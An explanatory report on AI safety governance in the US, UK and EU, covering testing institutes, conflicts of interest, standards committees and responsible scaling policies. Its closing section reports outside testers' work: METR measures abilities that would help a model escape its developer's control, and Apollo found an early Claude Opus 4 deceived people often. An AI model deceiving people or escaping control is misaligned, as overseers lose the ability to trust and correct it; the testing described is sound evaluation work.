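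PBS News' *AP sources* (2026) reports that the informal reporting line to the White House raised concerns about CAISI's independence. An elected president is entitled to supervise an agency, and supervision helps make it accountable, but officials may adjust a test result to suit a decision already made. While CAISI was publishing its assessments, outsiders could at least compare them with the decisions.

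The August framework is even harder to judge because the government had not released it as of September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. Tucker (2026) writes in *The government's AI guardrails are taking shape behind closed doors* that the process could influence how companies develop advanced AI, even though many details are confidential. Some secrecy is sensible, since publishing a test of whether a model helps with biological weapons might help someone make such a weapon. That risk would not justify hiding which companies agreed to testing or what happens when a model fails.

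### Growth, military advantage and elections

Governments have no shares in AI companies' profits in the way that founders do, but they have other reasons to want those companies to succeed. On 4 October 2026 Trump announced the Super Intelligence Force, the task force behind October's order on incidents. Its job is to coordinate federal policy and to "ensure that America continues to lead the World", in his words. Gulf News' *Trump unveils 'Super Intelligence Force' as US races ahead in AI* names its four leaders:

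- Jay Clayton, director of national intelligence
- Andrew Ferguson, chairman of the FTC
- Emil Michael, the Department of War's under secretary for research and engineering
- Scott Kupor, director of the federal personnel office

All four are serving officials, and none represents a university or a non-profit. Kupor was previously a managing partner at Andreessen Horowitz, the venture capital firm that promised in 2023 to oppose candidates who disagreed with it on technology. The Force is supposed to deal with consumers, public interest groups, religious organisations, infrastructure providers and AI companies, but Trump's list leaves out universities and trade unions. The listed groups may be heard, but they have no vote.

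Clayton said the consensus at Trump's September meeting with technology executives was that American leadership in AI was "the most important thing for national security". A government that believes this will hesitate to delay an American model if it expects a Chinese competitor to catch up. Military and intelligence agencies also have an interest in models that can break into computer systems, both as a threat and as a potential tool.

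As FTC chairman, Ferguson is investigating AI companies, but as a leader of the Force he is supposed to help keep them ahead. The inquiry may be serious despite this conflict. An FTC official called it industry-wide and said it would look for dangers to consumers, according to BNN Bloomberg's *FTC opens probe into AI giants including Anthropic and OpenAI* (2026). Ruberry (2026) reports in *US watchdog to investigate AI labs for potential consumer harms* that news of the inquiry came a day after the companies signed the accord.

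It also came five weeks before midterm elections in which many candidates campaigned against the expansion of AI. Elections can push a government towards stricter rules as well as weaker ones. But the timing doesn't prove that votes were the motive, since the FTC had opened the inquiry earlier in the year (Capelouto and Gold, 2026, *FTC probes OpenAI, Anthropic, and METR*).

The inquiry also covers the non-profit tester METR. The FTC may want METR's records only as evidence about the companies, but a small tester has fewer lawyers than OpenAI, and answering a long demand for documents could take up much of its staff's time.

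In Britain, the main interest competing with safety is economic growth. Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights, in *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026), found that the government had focused on AI's benefits for growth, although it had taken important steps on national security. Kanishka Narayan, the AI minister, told Parliament that he wanted the country "at the frontier of capturing the opportunity of AI", which he thought would happen only if people trusted AI. On that view, safety helps growth by building trust, but the two goals can still conflict when a safeguard slows growth more than the added trust helps it.

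The same people sometimes work on both goals. Until the end of September 2026, Jade Leung was both AISI's chief technology officer and the prime minister's adviser on AI. When she moved to part-time roles, Narayan thanked her for building up AISI and establishing "AI Growth Zones" across the country, according to the Cabinet Office's *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute* (2026). Her double role probably gave AISI more influence in government than CAISI has had. It also meant that one of the people responsible for finding faults in AI models was helping to promote the industry.

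Governments also put their own citizens first, and their safety decisions can affect researchers in other countries who have no say in them. After the American restrictions in 2026, a British parliamentary committee warned that a foreign power could cut off UK scientists' access to AI (Times Higher Education, *UK scientists at risk of losing AI access 'at a whim'*, 2026).

### Matt Clifford's move from ARIA to Anthropic

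Matt Clifford, a British entrepreneur, gave evidence to the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee as the prime minister's representative for the Bletchley summit (*Oral evidence*, 2023). He advised two prime ministers on AI and chaired the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), which spends public money on ambitious research, much of it related to AI. In September 2026 he joined Anthropic to run its government affairs outside North America, according to a news report quoted by the digital rights campaigner Penfrat (2026). He intended to keep the ARIA post.

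Officials had known about Clifford's appointment since 31 July. In August they agreed on safeguards under which he would stay out of ARIA decisions that might benefit Anthropic and would not use what he learned at ARIA to help the company. The appointment became public on 2 September. Two days later Chi Onwurah, who chairs the Commons science committee, called the arrangement "a clear conflict of interest" in the House of Commons letter *AI safety and ARIA governance* (2026). Clifford resigned from ARIA on 6 September. According to *Matt Clifford quits ARIA* (Stan, 2026), the safeguards had lasted five days.

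The science minister, Chris McDonald, let Clifford stay under stricter terms until 6 November while the department looked for a successor. During that time, ARIA could not agree any partnerships with Anthropic and had to report to the department every fortnight on how it was using the safeguards. Clifford also had to avoid using the ARIA post to support Anthropic's interests, fundraising or public profile.

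McDonald (2026) defended the government's handling of the case in a letter to Onwurah. He wrote that officials had assessed the conflict under the code of conduct for board members of public bodies, that the department's most senior civil servant had approved the safeguards, and that officials had kept them under review. He called the new terms "a comprehensive framework" but also asked officials to look for ways to strengthen the process. Onwurah had asked whether any conflict would be too serious to manage by having the person leave the room. McDonald's account implies that officials could have reached that conclusion, but he gave no example of a conflict that would meet that standard.

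Recusal works well when few decisions affect the company. At ARIA, a grant to almost any AI project might help Anthropic or one of its competitors, and someone had to judge each time whether the benefit was "disproportionate". Clifford would also keep his knowledge of the government's plans and his contacts with the people who made them. The terms did not bar him from lobbying ministers, which was his new job, as long as he didn't use his ARIA position to do it. Darling (2026), in *Matt Clifford joining Anthropic makes a joke of the UK's Sovereign AI*, complained that British start-ups would now have to compete with a lobbyist who was supposed to have been their champion.

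The letters show that officials considered the conflict manageable until the public heard about it. Nothing in them suggests that Clifford passed on confidential information. The case is also not evidence that Anthropic captured a safety standard, because ARIA funds research and doesn't regulate AI.

A ban on moves between government and AI companies would make it harder for governments to recruit the people with industry experience they need. Paul Christiano, CAISI's head of AI safety in July 2026, used to lead alignment research at OpenAI. A waiting period before senior officials could lobby for a company would do less harm to recruitment and would give their confidential knowledge time to go out of date.

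### What the Commons committee found missing

The House of Commons business committee began an inquiry into AI safety on 13 October 2026. At the first session it heard from former employees of OpenAI and Anthropic, then four large developers, and then AISI and senior officials. The committee's chair, Liam Byrne, said afterwards that officials had admitted the government "has still not decided how or when it will act", according to *House of Commons Committee opens major new inquiry into AI security risks* (2026).

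*Guardrails for growth*, which the committee published on 18 November 2026, called AISI's work invaluable but listed ten gaps in British safety rules, including no legal power to obtain a model and no independent verification of companies' safety claims. AISI is not a regulator, and voluntary cooperation does not guarantee that it will see a model before release or hear about an incident. If AISI concluded that a model's safeguards failed and the company disagreed, nobody could make the company act.

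Other gaps on the list include no power to halt a release and no requirement to produce evidence of safety beforehand. The second gap will be hard to fill if AISI is right that nobody can yet certify a model as safe. A law could sensibly start with what is already possible, such as access for testers and prompt incident reports, and require proof of safety once tests improve.

The committee also has a national interest in mind. Its title mentions growth before safety, and the committee hopes Britain could become a global leader in selling AI testing and assurance services abroad. That would give Britain a commercial reason to support independent verification, and possibly to prefer complicated tests that British firms could sell.

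### Who can bind everyone

The committee thinks decisions about acceptable risk "must ultimately rest with Government", accountable to Parliament and informed by research and academic institutions. This is a strong argument against having non-profits or academics set the rules themselves. Companies can refuse to join the planned Standards Authority or ignore a critical university paper, but they are legally bound by an act of Parliament. Only a law could require every developer in a country to spend the same extra month on testing.

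The committee's argument leaves decisions to elected politicians, but outsiders still have plenty of work to do in giving them evidence. Politicians who hear only from companies, and from agencies that depend on those companies, will get a limited range of evidence. The committee's summary mentions academic institutions as a source of advice but not unions, consumer groups or campaigners, though these may know more about who gets hurt.

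Britain also has limited power over foreign developers. The committee acknowledges that firms based in the United States and China make most of the advanced models, and British law reaches these firms mainly when they want to do business in Britain. The committee therefore wants to use the UK's G20 presidency in 2027 to work towards a global convention on AI safety. Until there is one, a British access law might lead some developers to hand over their models and others to release them elsewhere first.

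In the United States, the first step would be to give CAISI a basis in law. Brookings' *A technical AI government agency plays a vital role* argues that Congress should permanently authorise such an agency and staff it with well-paid, nonpartisan experts. One bill before Congress in the summer of 2026 would have permanently authorised CAISI and raised its budget to $20 million. This would have made CAISI harder for a president to abolish, but would not have required companies to give it their models. A more ambitious draft, the Great American AI Act, would have authorised $100 million and put CAISI in charge of licensing private auditors. Frontier developers would have had to hire one of these auditors, but could have ignored its recommendations.

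## Who sits on the committees that write technical standards

Even a government that can bind every developer usually leaves the tests and procedures to others. The EU AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to reduce the risk to people's health, safety and rights to an "acceptable" level, but doesn't define that level. Committees at the European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC have to turn such words into requirements. Harmonised standards used to deal mostly with product safety, such as how easily a toy catches fire. The AI Act is the first law to use them as proof of compliance with fundamental rights, according to Mélanie Gornet and Winston Maxwell of the Institut Polytechnique de Paris. Their observation is cited in *Bias baked in*, a January 2025 report by Corporate Europe Observatory, a group that campaigns against corporate influence in Brussels.

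### How EN 18286 became a harmonised standard

EN 18286, the first harmonised standard for the AI Act, sets requirements for a quality management system, which is the set of procedures and records a company uses to control how it develops and maintains its AI systems. The standard took almost three and a half years to go from a request to a text with legal effect.

| Date | Step | Who acts |
| --- | --- | --- |
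| May 2023 | Request for standards, amended in 2025 | European Commission |
| 2023 to 2025 | Drafting | A working group of JTC 21 |
| 30 October 2025 | The draft goes to public enquiry | Anyone, through a national standards body |
| June 2026 | Formal vote closes | National standards bodies |
| 12 July 2026 | Adoption | CEN and CENELEC |
| 14 October 2026 | Reference in the EU's Official Journal takes effect | European Commission |

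Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes* (2026) gives the last two dates. iTeh's catalogue entries *prEN 18286* and *Artificial intelligence* cover the enquiry and the vote.

JTC 21 is the joint committee on AI that CEN and CENELEC set up in June 2021. In February 2026 the European Commission told the European Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about EU institutions, that seven Commission officials had registered as observers on the committee. It said these observers attend meetings and explain the law but neither draft nor vote. It also said that about a dozen officials reviewed all the drafts in February 2025 and found problems with how detailed the requirements were and how the standards fitted together.

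The European Commission has more power once a standard is finished. It checks whether the standard reflects the law, and the standard gives a presumption of conformity only after its reference is published in the Official Journal. National governments and the European Parliament can object afterwards, and the Commission can then restrict or withdraw the reference.

The presumption of conformity covers only the requirements that the standard covers. A company that follows EN 18286 has a recognised way to meet the Act's article on quality management, but it must show in some other way that its data are suitable and its system is accurate. CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) exaggerates when it says "This standard changes everything," because the other standards are not yet available.

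Those standards are late, which is partly why the EU changed the law. *Regulation 2026/1744* (2026) names the delay as one reason why compliance had become a heavier burden than expected. *EU AI Act Deadlines Extended to December 2027* (Mills, 2026) reports that the regulation postponed the duties for uses such as recruitment by 16 months, to 2 December 2027, but did not postpone the duty to tell people when they are dealing with an AI system, which took effect in August 2026. The Commission took three months to give EN 18286 legal effect after its adoption. At that speed, CEN and CENELEC would have to adopt the remaining standards by early September 2027 for companies to be able to rely on them from 2 December, and companies also need time to put them into practice.

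To meet their end-of-2026 target, CEN and CENELEC asked JTC 21 in October 2025 to form a small group of experts to finish six of the most delayed drafts, according to CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC's Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025). They also cut the number of stages before publication. The law firm CMS noted that several committee members warned this could undermine consensus. The small group was to consist of people already active in the committee, which favours organisations that could afford to take part.

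### Where an outsider can act and what it costs

A person joins JTC 21 through a national standards body, usually by paying a membership fee and then asking to join the national delegation. Experts normally pay for their own travel and hotels. The largest burden is probably time. Natalia Giorgi, who represents the European Trade Union Confederation (ETUC), told Corporate Europe Observatory that attending meetings while collecting her members' feedback was a full-time job. An expert from another non-profit waited nine months to get access to the documents.

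| Stage | What an outsider can do | Main cost or limit |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Before the request | Advise the Commission | The Commission directly consults four recognised organisations |
| Drafting | Propose wording and defend it in a working group | Fees, travel and years of meetings |
| National committee | Help decide how a country votes | Membership of the national body |
| Public enquiry | Comment on the complete draft | Staff time, and the drafters have already made the main choices |
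| After the reference appears | Persuade a government or the European Parliament to object | Outsiders cannot object themselves |

Commenting in the public enquiry is the cheapest way to participate, but drafting probably offers the most influence. According to Kris Shrishak of the Irish Council for Civil Liberties, who took part in standard-setting for a long time, a draft often starts as an empty page and an open call for contributions. A company that already has an internal policy can submit it, and the other participants then discuss that text. Trade unions and universities rarely have a policy for managing AI products that they could submit.

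Few people write the standards. An officer on one national AI committee said that about twenty people followed the work and at most five did the writing. This helps large companies, which can pay someone to be one of the five, but a single persistent expert from a non-profit could also affect a text far more than one would expect from the membership figures.

### How many members come from companies

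CEN and CENELEC do not publish a list of members, so Corporate Europe Observatory compiled one. It found 143 people by searching LinkedIn for people who mentioned JTC 21, adding people whom others described as taking part, and checking conference profiles and similar material.

| Group | People | Share |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Companies | 54 | 38% |
| Consultancies | 24 | 17% |
| Academia and think tanks | 23 | 16% |
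| Civil society | 13 | 9% |
| Others | 29 | 20% |

Companies and consultancies together made up 78 of the 143, or 55%. The report gives no breakdown of the other 29.

This list was incomplete. European Commission officials said in their *Response to Corporate Europe Observatory (CEO)* (2025) that more than 200 experts had registered. If the true figure was 200, the industry share could be anywhere from 39%, if none of the 57 missing people worked for a company or consultancy, to about 68%, if all of them did. There could easily be a bias in who lists their membership online, though Corporate Europe Observatory saw no reason to expect one. Consultants find clients on LinkedIn, so they have much more reason than civil servants to advertise their committee work.

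The Commission acknowledged at the time that industry still made up the majority of participants and called this "a functional feature" of highly technical standards. It also said there were far more experts on law and fundamental rights, and far more people representing consumers and workers, than on committees for other safety laws.

A year later, however, the Commission told the Ombudsman that civil society, public authorities, academics and "independents" make up more than half of JTC 21's experts. It based this on a questionnaire that JTC 21's task group on inclusiveness sent to members in March 2025. The results are on a platform that requires a login, and the Commission's reply gives neither the exact shares nor the number of people who answered.

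Both counts could be right if some consultants described themselves as independent. Moving the 24 consultants out of the industry group in Corporate Europe Observatory's table leaves companies with 38% and everyone else with 62%. It is unclear which group a consultant belongs in, because some advise small charities, others work for the largest AI companies, and they don't have to declare publicly who pays them.

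The count is also weaker evidence that Big Tech dominates than the campaign group suggests. More than half of the company representatives worked for European firms in industries such as telecoms and medical devices. Nearly a quarter of the company representatives worked for American corporations (about 13 of the 143 people counted overall), and four more worked for the Chinese company Huawei. The evidence of dominance comes mainly from interviews with more than ten people active in European AI standard-setting, several of them anonymous. One recalled hearing people from seven countries make very similar points in a meeting and later finding out that they all had the same line manager. That is a serious complaint about how committees judge consensus, though an interview can't show how often this happens.

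### Why votes matter more than headcount

The 143 people influence the drafting, but national standards bodies, not individuals, vote on the drafts. Each body has a "mirror committee" that agrees on the country's position, and the head of the delegation must present that position even if he or she disagrees with it. Sending more experts doesn't give a country more votes.

A headcount can be a misleading measure of industry's influence. Suppose ten countries each have a mirror committee of ten people, six of them from industry. Industry has 60% of the people, but if each committee decided by majority and the industry members all agreed, they would determine all ten countries' votes. If the forty people from outside industry instead filled the committees of four countries, the headcount would be the same, but they would determine four of the ten votes. Real committees look for consensus, so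 a determined minority can often delay a decision or get a change, and companies frequently disagree with each other.

Who sits on the mirror committees therefore matters at least as much as who sits on JTC 21. Corporate Europe Observatory's *Setting the rules of their own game* (2025) puts the corporate share of members at 56% in France, 58% in the Netherlands and 50% in the United Kingdom, whose standards body still takes part despite Brexit. Only two of the 89 British members came from civil society. These three countries are among the few that publish a membership list, so committees elsewhere could look quite different.

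A multinational can join the national body in every country where it has a branch, while a charity with one office can join only one. Microsoft employees regularly headed the German, British and Irish delegations, according to the same press release. They had to follow the agreed national position, but one JTC 21 expert said a delegate can still affect the outcome by supporting a proposal without enthusiasm or asking for clarification at the right moment.

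### What a one-third limit would require

These committees would change considerably under the rules of the American National Standards Institute (ANSI), which accredits American standards bodies. ANSI requires a balance of interests on the committees that approve standards. Its traditional test is that no single interest category should have more than one-third of the members of a committee dealing with safety, or a majority on any other committee.

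By Corporate Europe Observatory's figures, the committee has 78 members from companies and consultancies and 65 others. If the 78 counted as one category, the rule would limit them to a third of the committee. The committee would then have to add at least 91 people from outside industry, for a total of 234, or cut its industry members from 78 to 32.

But the result depends on how one defines a category. If consultants counted separately, the 54 company representatives would require 108 other people. There were already 89, so only 19 more would have to join. ANSI's categories commonly separate companies that make a product from those that use it, so a bank that buys AI software might fall into a different category from the company that sells it. A committee could then satisfy the rule while businesses held most of the seats.

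In Europe the limit would also have to apply to the national mirror committees, which decide the votes. The Dutch committee had 30 industry members out of 52 and would need 38 more people from outside industry to meet the limit. Many countries would struggle to find that many outsiders with the necessary knowledge, and a non-profit that filled a seat without reading the drafts would add little. If the committee removed company engineers instead, it would lose much of its practical knowledge.

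### Paid seats, liaison status and zero drafts

The EU pays for under-represented groups to take part in standards work but does not limit the number of industry members. Its 2012 regulation on standards recognises four kinds of interest that need this help, and one organisation for each receives EU grants. The figures below are yearly averages from the Commission and cover all of the organisations' standards work, from household products to AI.

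| Organisation | Whom or what it represents | Average EU grant | Role in JTC 21 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ANEC | Consumers | €1.37 million | Experts in every working group |
| ECOS | The environment | €833,000 | Mostly follows the work |
| ETUC | Workers | €366,000 | Leads the inclusiveness task group |
| Small Business Standards | Small companies | €1.65 million | Leads the working group that drafted EN 18286 |

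None of the four organisations can vote, and the one with the largest grant represents businesses. Small companies need help against larger ones, but they also have a profit motive, and an AI start-up may want a looser standard than a consumer group does. ETUC's grant would cover well under half the salary Thomas estimates for one AI engineer in the United States. The Commission says that grants mostly offset the organisations' costs of taking part, while Corporate Europe Observatory thinks the money is often not enough.

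If each additional outsider needed €50,000 a year for travel and part of a salary, the 91 people needed to meet the one-third limit would cost about €4.6 million a year, slightly more than the EU pays all four organisations for all their standards work. The cost per person is invented, but the estimate suggests that money alone would not rule out a more balanced committee.

The EU also funds individual experts through a scheme called StandICT. StandICT.eu's *Artificial intelligence* (2026) lists one of the scheme's fellows, Christian Grafenauer, as a convenor for EN 18286. A convenor runs a group's discussions and judges when it has reached consensus. Marta Janczarski, a Microsoft employee, edited the standard's text in JTC 21 in early 2025.

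Many European standards start at the international level, where outsiders have less support. At the end of 2023, 35% of CEN's standards and 81% of CENELEC's were direct adoptions of texts from ISO and IEC, the two main international standards bodies. More than a third of JTC 21's planned AI standards closely resembled international ones. An outside organisation can apply to ISO for liaison status, which at its fullest lets it see documents, attend a committee's meetings and nominate experts to its working groups, but not vote. The four EU-funded organisations get no automatic place at ISO. Camille Dornier, who followed the AI work for the European consumer organisation BEUC, said taking part there as well would require double the resources.

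In the United States, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), CAISI's parent agency, began a pilot in 2025 meant to give standards committees a text to start from. NIST asks the public for comments on a topic, writes a preliminary text called a zero draft, and offers it to a private standards body. Early topics included how to document datasets and models and how to test AI systems. An academic or a small charity can send comments without paying a fee or travelling, but companies can comment too and have more staff to do it. NIST decides which suggestions to use, and the private committee that receives the draft can rewrite it.

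### What outsiders have changed

The best-documented fight over the content of EN 18286 was about ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard on managing AI in an organisation, which Janczarski had also edited. According to an expert who sat on both the international and the European committee, American technology companies pushed hard for JTC 21 to adopt it as the European standard on quality management. Other experts objected that it did not fit the AI Act, and the dispute delayed the start of work on quality management by more than a year.

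The main disagreement was over the meaning of "risk". ISO treats it as risk to the organisation, whereas under the AI Act it means risk to people's health, safety and fundamental rights. Suppose a recruitment tool wrongly rejects disabled applicants. Fixing it would cost the company €2 million, and the company expects to lose €500,000 in complaints if it does nothing. If the company considers only the risk to itself, leaving the fault alone looks sensible. Under the AI Act's definition, the risk it has to manage is the harm to the applicants, however little that harm costs the company.

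JTC 21 eventually agreed to go through the international text line by line and depart from it where the law required. The Commission also ruled that ISO/IEC 42001 was unsuitable for meeting the Act's quality management requirements. Europe therefore got a different standard from the one some large companies had wanted.

It is much harder to say how much of this was due to non-profits or academics. The accounts credit unnamed "experts" and the Commission, whose objection alone could have denied the international standard legal effect in Europe. Civil society members told Corporate Europe Observatory that they had improved protection for fundamental rights in the drafts, but gave no example of a clause they had added or removed. They may be right, since they were reportedly very active in the working groups. Outsiders cannot check this because the committee's minutes are secret and its code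 of conduct tells members not to reveal who else took part or whom they work for.

Even a better text may not lead to a better result, because standards tend to prescribe a process, such as steps to find and reduce bias in data, rather than an outcome. Shrishak warned that a company can follow every step and still sell a system that harms people. Sebastian Hallensleben, the committee's chair, agreed that this focus on process tends to make outcomes harder to enforce. Outsiders who want to protect job applicants may therefore need to argue for a limit on how often a system may make certain errors, the kind of requirement that costs companies most.

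Corporate Europe Observatory complained to the Ombudsman about the secrecy in July 2025. It wanted the Commission to publish experts' affiliations, make consultants name their clients, and apply rules like those for the Commission's own expert groups. The Commission replied that the conflict-of-interest rule for those groups would keep AI providers off the committee and deprive it of their expertise. That is a good reason not to copy the rule, but it doesn't justify hiding affiliations, because company engineers could take part just as well if the public knew their employers. The Commission also argued that disclosing working papers would harm the commercial interests of CEN and CENELEC, which sell standards through their national members.

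The EU's highest court ruled in 2024 that the public has a right to see finished harmonised standards because they form part of EU law. European Ombudsman Teresa Anjinho pointed out in *Meeting concerning how the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability* (2026) that the court did not decide whether the same applies to agendas, minutes and lists of participants. She closed the case on 25 November 2026. The European Ombudsman's *How the European Commission ensures transparency and accountability* (2026) found no maladministration and accepted that the Commission reviews the substance of standards before approving them. Anjinho nevertheless encouraged the Commission to press the standards bodies for more openness and suggested several ways to do so. Her suggestions are not binding, so CEN and CENELEC can continue to withhold participants' names and minutes.

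## How non-profits start, test and defend safety norms

A non-profit that wants to influence a European standard must get a seat on a committee, pay a fee and attend meetings for years, though it can publish its own proposal at any time. Most such proposals have no effect, but one from 2023 became the model for the safety frameworks that a dozen AI developers have since adopted. California and New York now require the largest developers to have such a framework.

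### From a proposal to a legal duty

The proposal came from ARC Evals, the testing team of the Alignment Research Center, which became a separate non-profit called METR in December 2023. The team called its idea a responsible scaling policy, where "scaling" means making models more capable. METR's *Responsible Scaling Policies (RSPs)* (2023) lists five things a developer should settle in advance:

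- Limits: which test results would show that it may be unsafe to go further
- Protections: which safeguards the developer needs at its current level
- Evaluation: how it will catch early signs of danger
- Response: whether it will pause if it cannot improve its safeguards in time
- Accountability: how outsiders can check that it keeps its word

One of the team's examples was a model that could help someone make a biological weapon. The developer would have to stop users from getting that help and stop thieves from taking the model's weights. If it couldn't prevent misuse by users, it should not deploy the model, even among its own staff. If it couldn't prevent theft, it should secure the weights as well as possible and not build any more models with that ability until its security improved.

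Companies were already testing models for dangerous abilities, but deciding beforehand how to respond to a bad result was new. ARC Evals hoped this would appeal both to people who feared a catastrophe and to people who thought it was too early to worry, because a developer would have to stop only if the tests found dangerous abilities.

Anthropic published the first policy of this kind on 19 September 2023, a week before ARC Evals published its own explanation. The non-profit had been consulting companies privately. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* describes its commitments as in the spirit of a framework by ARC Evals and Paul Christiano, who later joined the US government's testing body. In its announcement, Anthropic credited ARC Evals with "originating and spearheading" the framework. This is unusually good evidence of a non-profit's influence, since companies seldom name the outsider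 who gave them an idea.

The British government took up the idea within weeks. In October 2023 it published a list of good practices for what it called responsible capability scaling. Dario Amodei then presented Anthropic's policy to other companies and governments at the Bletchley summit. *Responsible Scaling*, by Anderson-Samways, Ee and colleagues, used the government's list to evaluate that policy.

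At the AI summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies promised the British and South Korean governments that they would publish their own safety frameworks. The EU's code of practice, which independent experts drafted, followed in July 2025, and California's Senate Bill 53 (SB 53) became law that September.

| Date | Document | What it added | Must a developer stop if its safeguards fall short? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
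| September 2023 | ARC Evals' proposal | A link between test results and safeguards | Yes, with an exception it must declare openly |
| September 2023 | Anthropic's first policy | Commitments by a real company | Yes, except in an "extreme emergency" |
| May 2024 | Seoul commitments | The same promise from 16 companies | Yes, by thresholds that each company sets |
| July 2025 | EU code of practice | A recognised way to meet a legal duty | Yes, by criteria that each signatory sets |
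| September 2025 | California's SB 53 | A legal duty to publish a framework and follow it | Only if its own framework requires it |
| February 2026 | Anthropic's third policy | Regular risk reports and public safety goals | No |

SB 53 covers developers that train a model with more than 10<sup>26</sup> calculations, and its main duties apply to those with yearly revenue above $500 million. They must publish a framework, follow it, and explain any major change within 30 days. They must also report serious safety incidents to the state, normally within 15 days, and may not punish employees who warn of a catastrophic danger. California's attorney general can seek up to $1 million for each violation. New York's RAISE Act, which Governor Kathy Hochul signed in December 2025, has similar requirements but gives developers only 72 hours to report an incident.

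Non-profits worked directly on the California law, SB 53. In California, an outside group can "sponsor" a bill, which means it helps develop the text and campaigns for it. Senator Scott Wiener wrote SB 53, and its sponsors included Encode, a youth-led group that campaigns on AI, and Economic Security California Action, which mostly works on economic policy. The Center for AI Safety's political arm co-sponsored a stricter bill by Wiener in 2024. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed that bill, which would have required outside audits. SB 53 only requires developers to describe how they use outside assessors.

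Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, count 11 other companies with frameworks like Anthropic's and describe these frameworks as a foundation for the laws in California, New York and the EU. Anthropic makes a similar claim about its own influence, which it has an interest in exaggerating, but the resemblance between the texts supports it. It is harder to know what would have happened without ARC Evals, because governments were looking for a way to regulate frontier AI in 2023 and might have found another.

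The idea became somewhat weaker when it was written into law. In 2023 METR predicted that outsiders would probably want higher standards than developers had set for themselves. California's SB 53 instead made each developer's own standard enforceable. A company that promises little therefore has little to comply with, although it must publish its promises.

### Why Anthropic dropped its promise to pause

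Anthropic at first treated its commitment to pause training or delay deployment as the centre of its policy. *Responsible Capability Scaling*, its 2023 statement for the British government, called this commitment perhaps the policy's "most notable aspect".

However, the promise always had an exception, and ARC Evals had suggested one. ARC Evals worried that careful developers would stop while reckless ones carried on, so it proposed that a company could continue if its rivals' work was unacceptably dangerous and the company had tried everything else, including lobbying intensively for regulation. The company would have to tell its staff, its board and the authorities that its work was no longer safe.

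Anthropic's first exception covered only cases such as a "clearly bad actor" about to cause a global catastrophe. The second version, in October 2024, let the company relax its safeguards if a competitor was about to reach one of Anthropic's danger thresholds without equivalent safeguards. Williams and Freund point out that the change was in a footnote.

The third version, on 24 February 2026, dropped the pause commitment altogether. Anthropic (2026) gave three main reasons in its announcement:

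1. Tests had not given clear answers. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue that the risk was low, but passing them didn't prove that the risk was high either. A long laboratory trial was also inconclusive, and by the time such studies finished, more powerful models were available.
2. Governments had acted slowly and had come to care more about competitiveness and growth.
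3. One company might be unable to provide the strongest safeguards alone. Anthropic cited the research organisation RAND, which had judged that security against the most capable state hackers was "currently not possible".

Williams and Freund add a fourth reason, which is that Anthropic's old policy gave the company an incentive not to admit that a model had reached a threshold, because doing so could trigger very expensive safeguards or a pause.

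The first reason is a problem for the non-profit's original design as well as for Anthropic. ARC Evals had warned in 2023 that the science of testing was very new and that tests might not detect danger reliably without constant false alarms. A promise that depends on a test result can't work well if nobody agrees on the result. The second and third reasons explain why a pause would have serious drawbacks, but they don't show that continuing is safe. Williams and Freund argue that a company which sees regulation as the only solution should campaign harder for it, and they thought Anthropic had campaigned less than its own reasoning required.

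In place of the pause, Anthropic promised to report on the risks of its models every three to six months, publish a list of nonbinding safety goals, and grade itself on them. It kept its existing safeguards and promised to try to match a competitor's better ones if the cost was comparable. Outside review of a risk report is required only if a model is extremely capable and Anthropic has removed a significant amount from the published version.

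Outside specialists had mixed opinions. Williams and Freund, writing for the Centre for the Governance of AI, disliked the change at first but came to prefer it to a promise that Anthropic would not keep. Their main remaining worry was that other companies would copy the weaker commitments but not the new reports. According to Engadget's *Anthropic weakens its safety pledge*, Chris Painter, the director of METR, welcomed the reports but feared a "frog-boiling" effect, in which a company accepts slightly more danger each time without noticing a clear line. Engadget linked the change to pressure from the Pentagon, which Anthropic did not mention among its reasons.

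Other people felt that Anthropic had misled them. In the discussion of *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* on the forum LessWrong, one commenter recalled never being told by Anthropic employees that the promise depended on what competitors did. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz reported in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that many close observers thought the company had broken its word, and that some had stopped believing any developer's safety commitments. The exception had been public, but most people don't check the footnotes to a company's main promise.

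Even so, Amodei announced on 30 November 2026 that Anthropic had paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security measures could catch up (Eadicicco, 2026, *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*). Evidently, a company can hold back without having promised to. But this pause covers only general release, whereas the 2023 promise also covered training, and Anthropic can end the pause whenever it chooses. Amodei still calls a halt to AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", though he wants laws that would slow the most advanced work at every company (Amodei, 2026, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*).

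Outsiders also have to keep up with changes to the policy. Anthropic (2026) lists four further versions on its website, the last of which took effect on 8 July 2026. It publishes a marked-up copy of each, which helps, but someone still has to read them and notice what has been removed.

### What outside testers get to see

METR mainly tests whether models can carry out long tasks on their own, including tasks that would help a model escape its developer's control. Apollo Research, a London group that started in 2023 with support from a non-profit, looks for signs that a model deceives people or secretly pursues its own goals. Both rely on developers for access to unreleased models.

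In 2025, for example, OpenAI let METR test GPT-5 before release, read some of its reasoning traces (the steps a model writes out before it answers) and ask how the company had trained it. METR estimated that GPT-5 had an even chance of finishing software tasks that take a skilled person a little over two hours. It concluded that the model was unlikely to cause a catastrophe by acting on its own.

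OpenAI's legal and communications staff had to approve METR's report before publication because METR had seen confidential material. METR disclosed this and noted that its other published reports had not needed such approval. Readers could therefore take the approval into account, but they could not know what METR would have written without it. A tester that accepts such a condition may learn much more than one that refuses, but it also gives the company some control over what the public learns.

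Sometimes the developer publishes the finding. Apollo tested an early version of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and advised against deploying it, inside or outside the company, because it deceived people so often. Anthropic included this advice in the safety document it published with the finished model in May 2025. The company said it had also seen similar behaviour and had largely fixed the cause before release. Apollo's advice may have added urgency, but Anthropic's account doesn't show that it would have released the early version without the warning.

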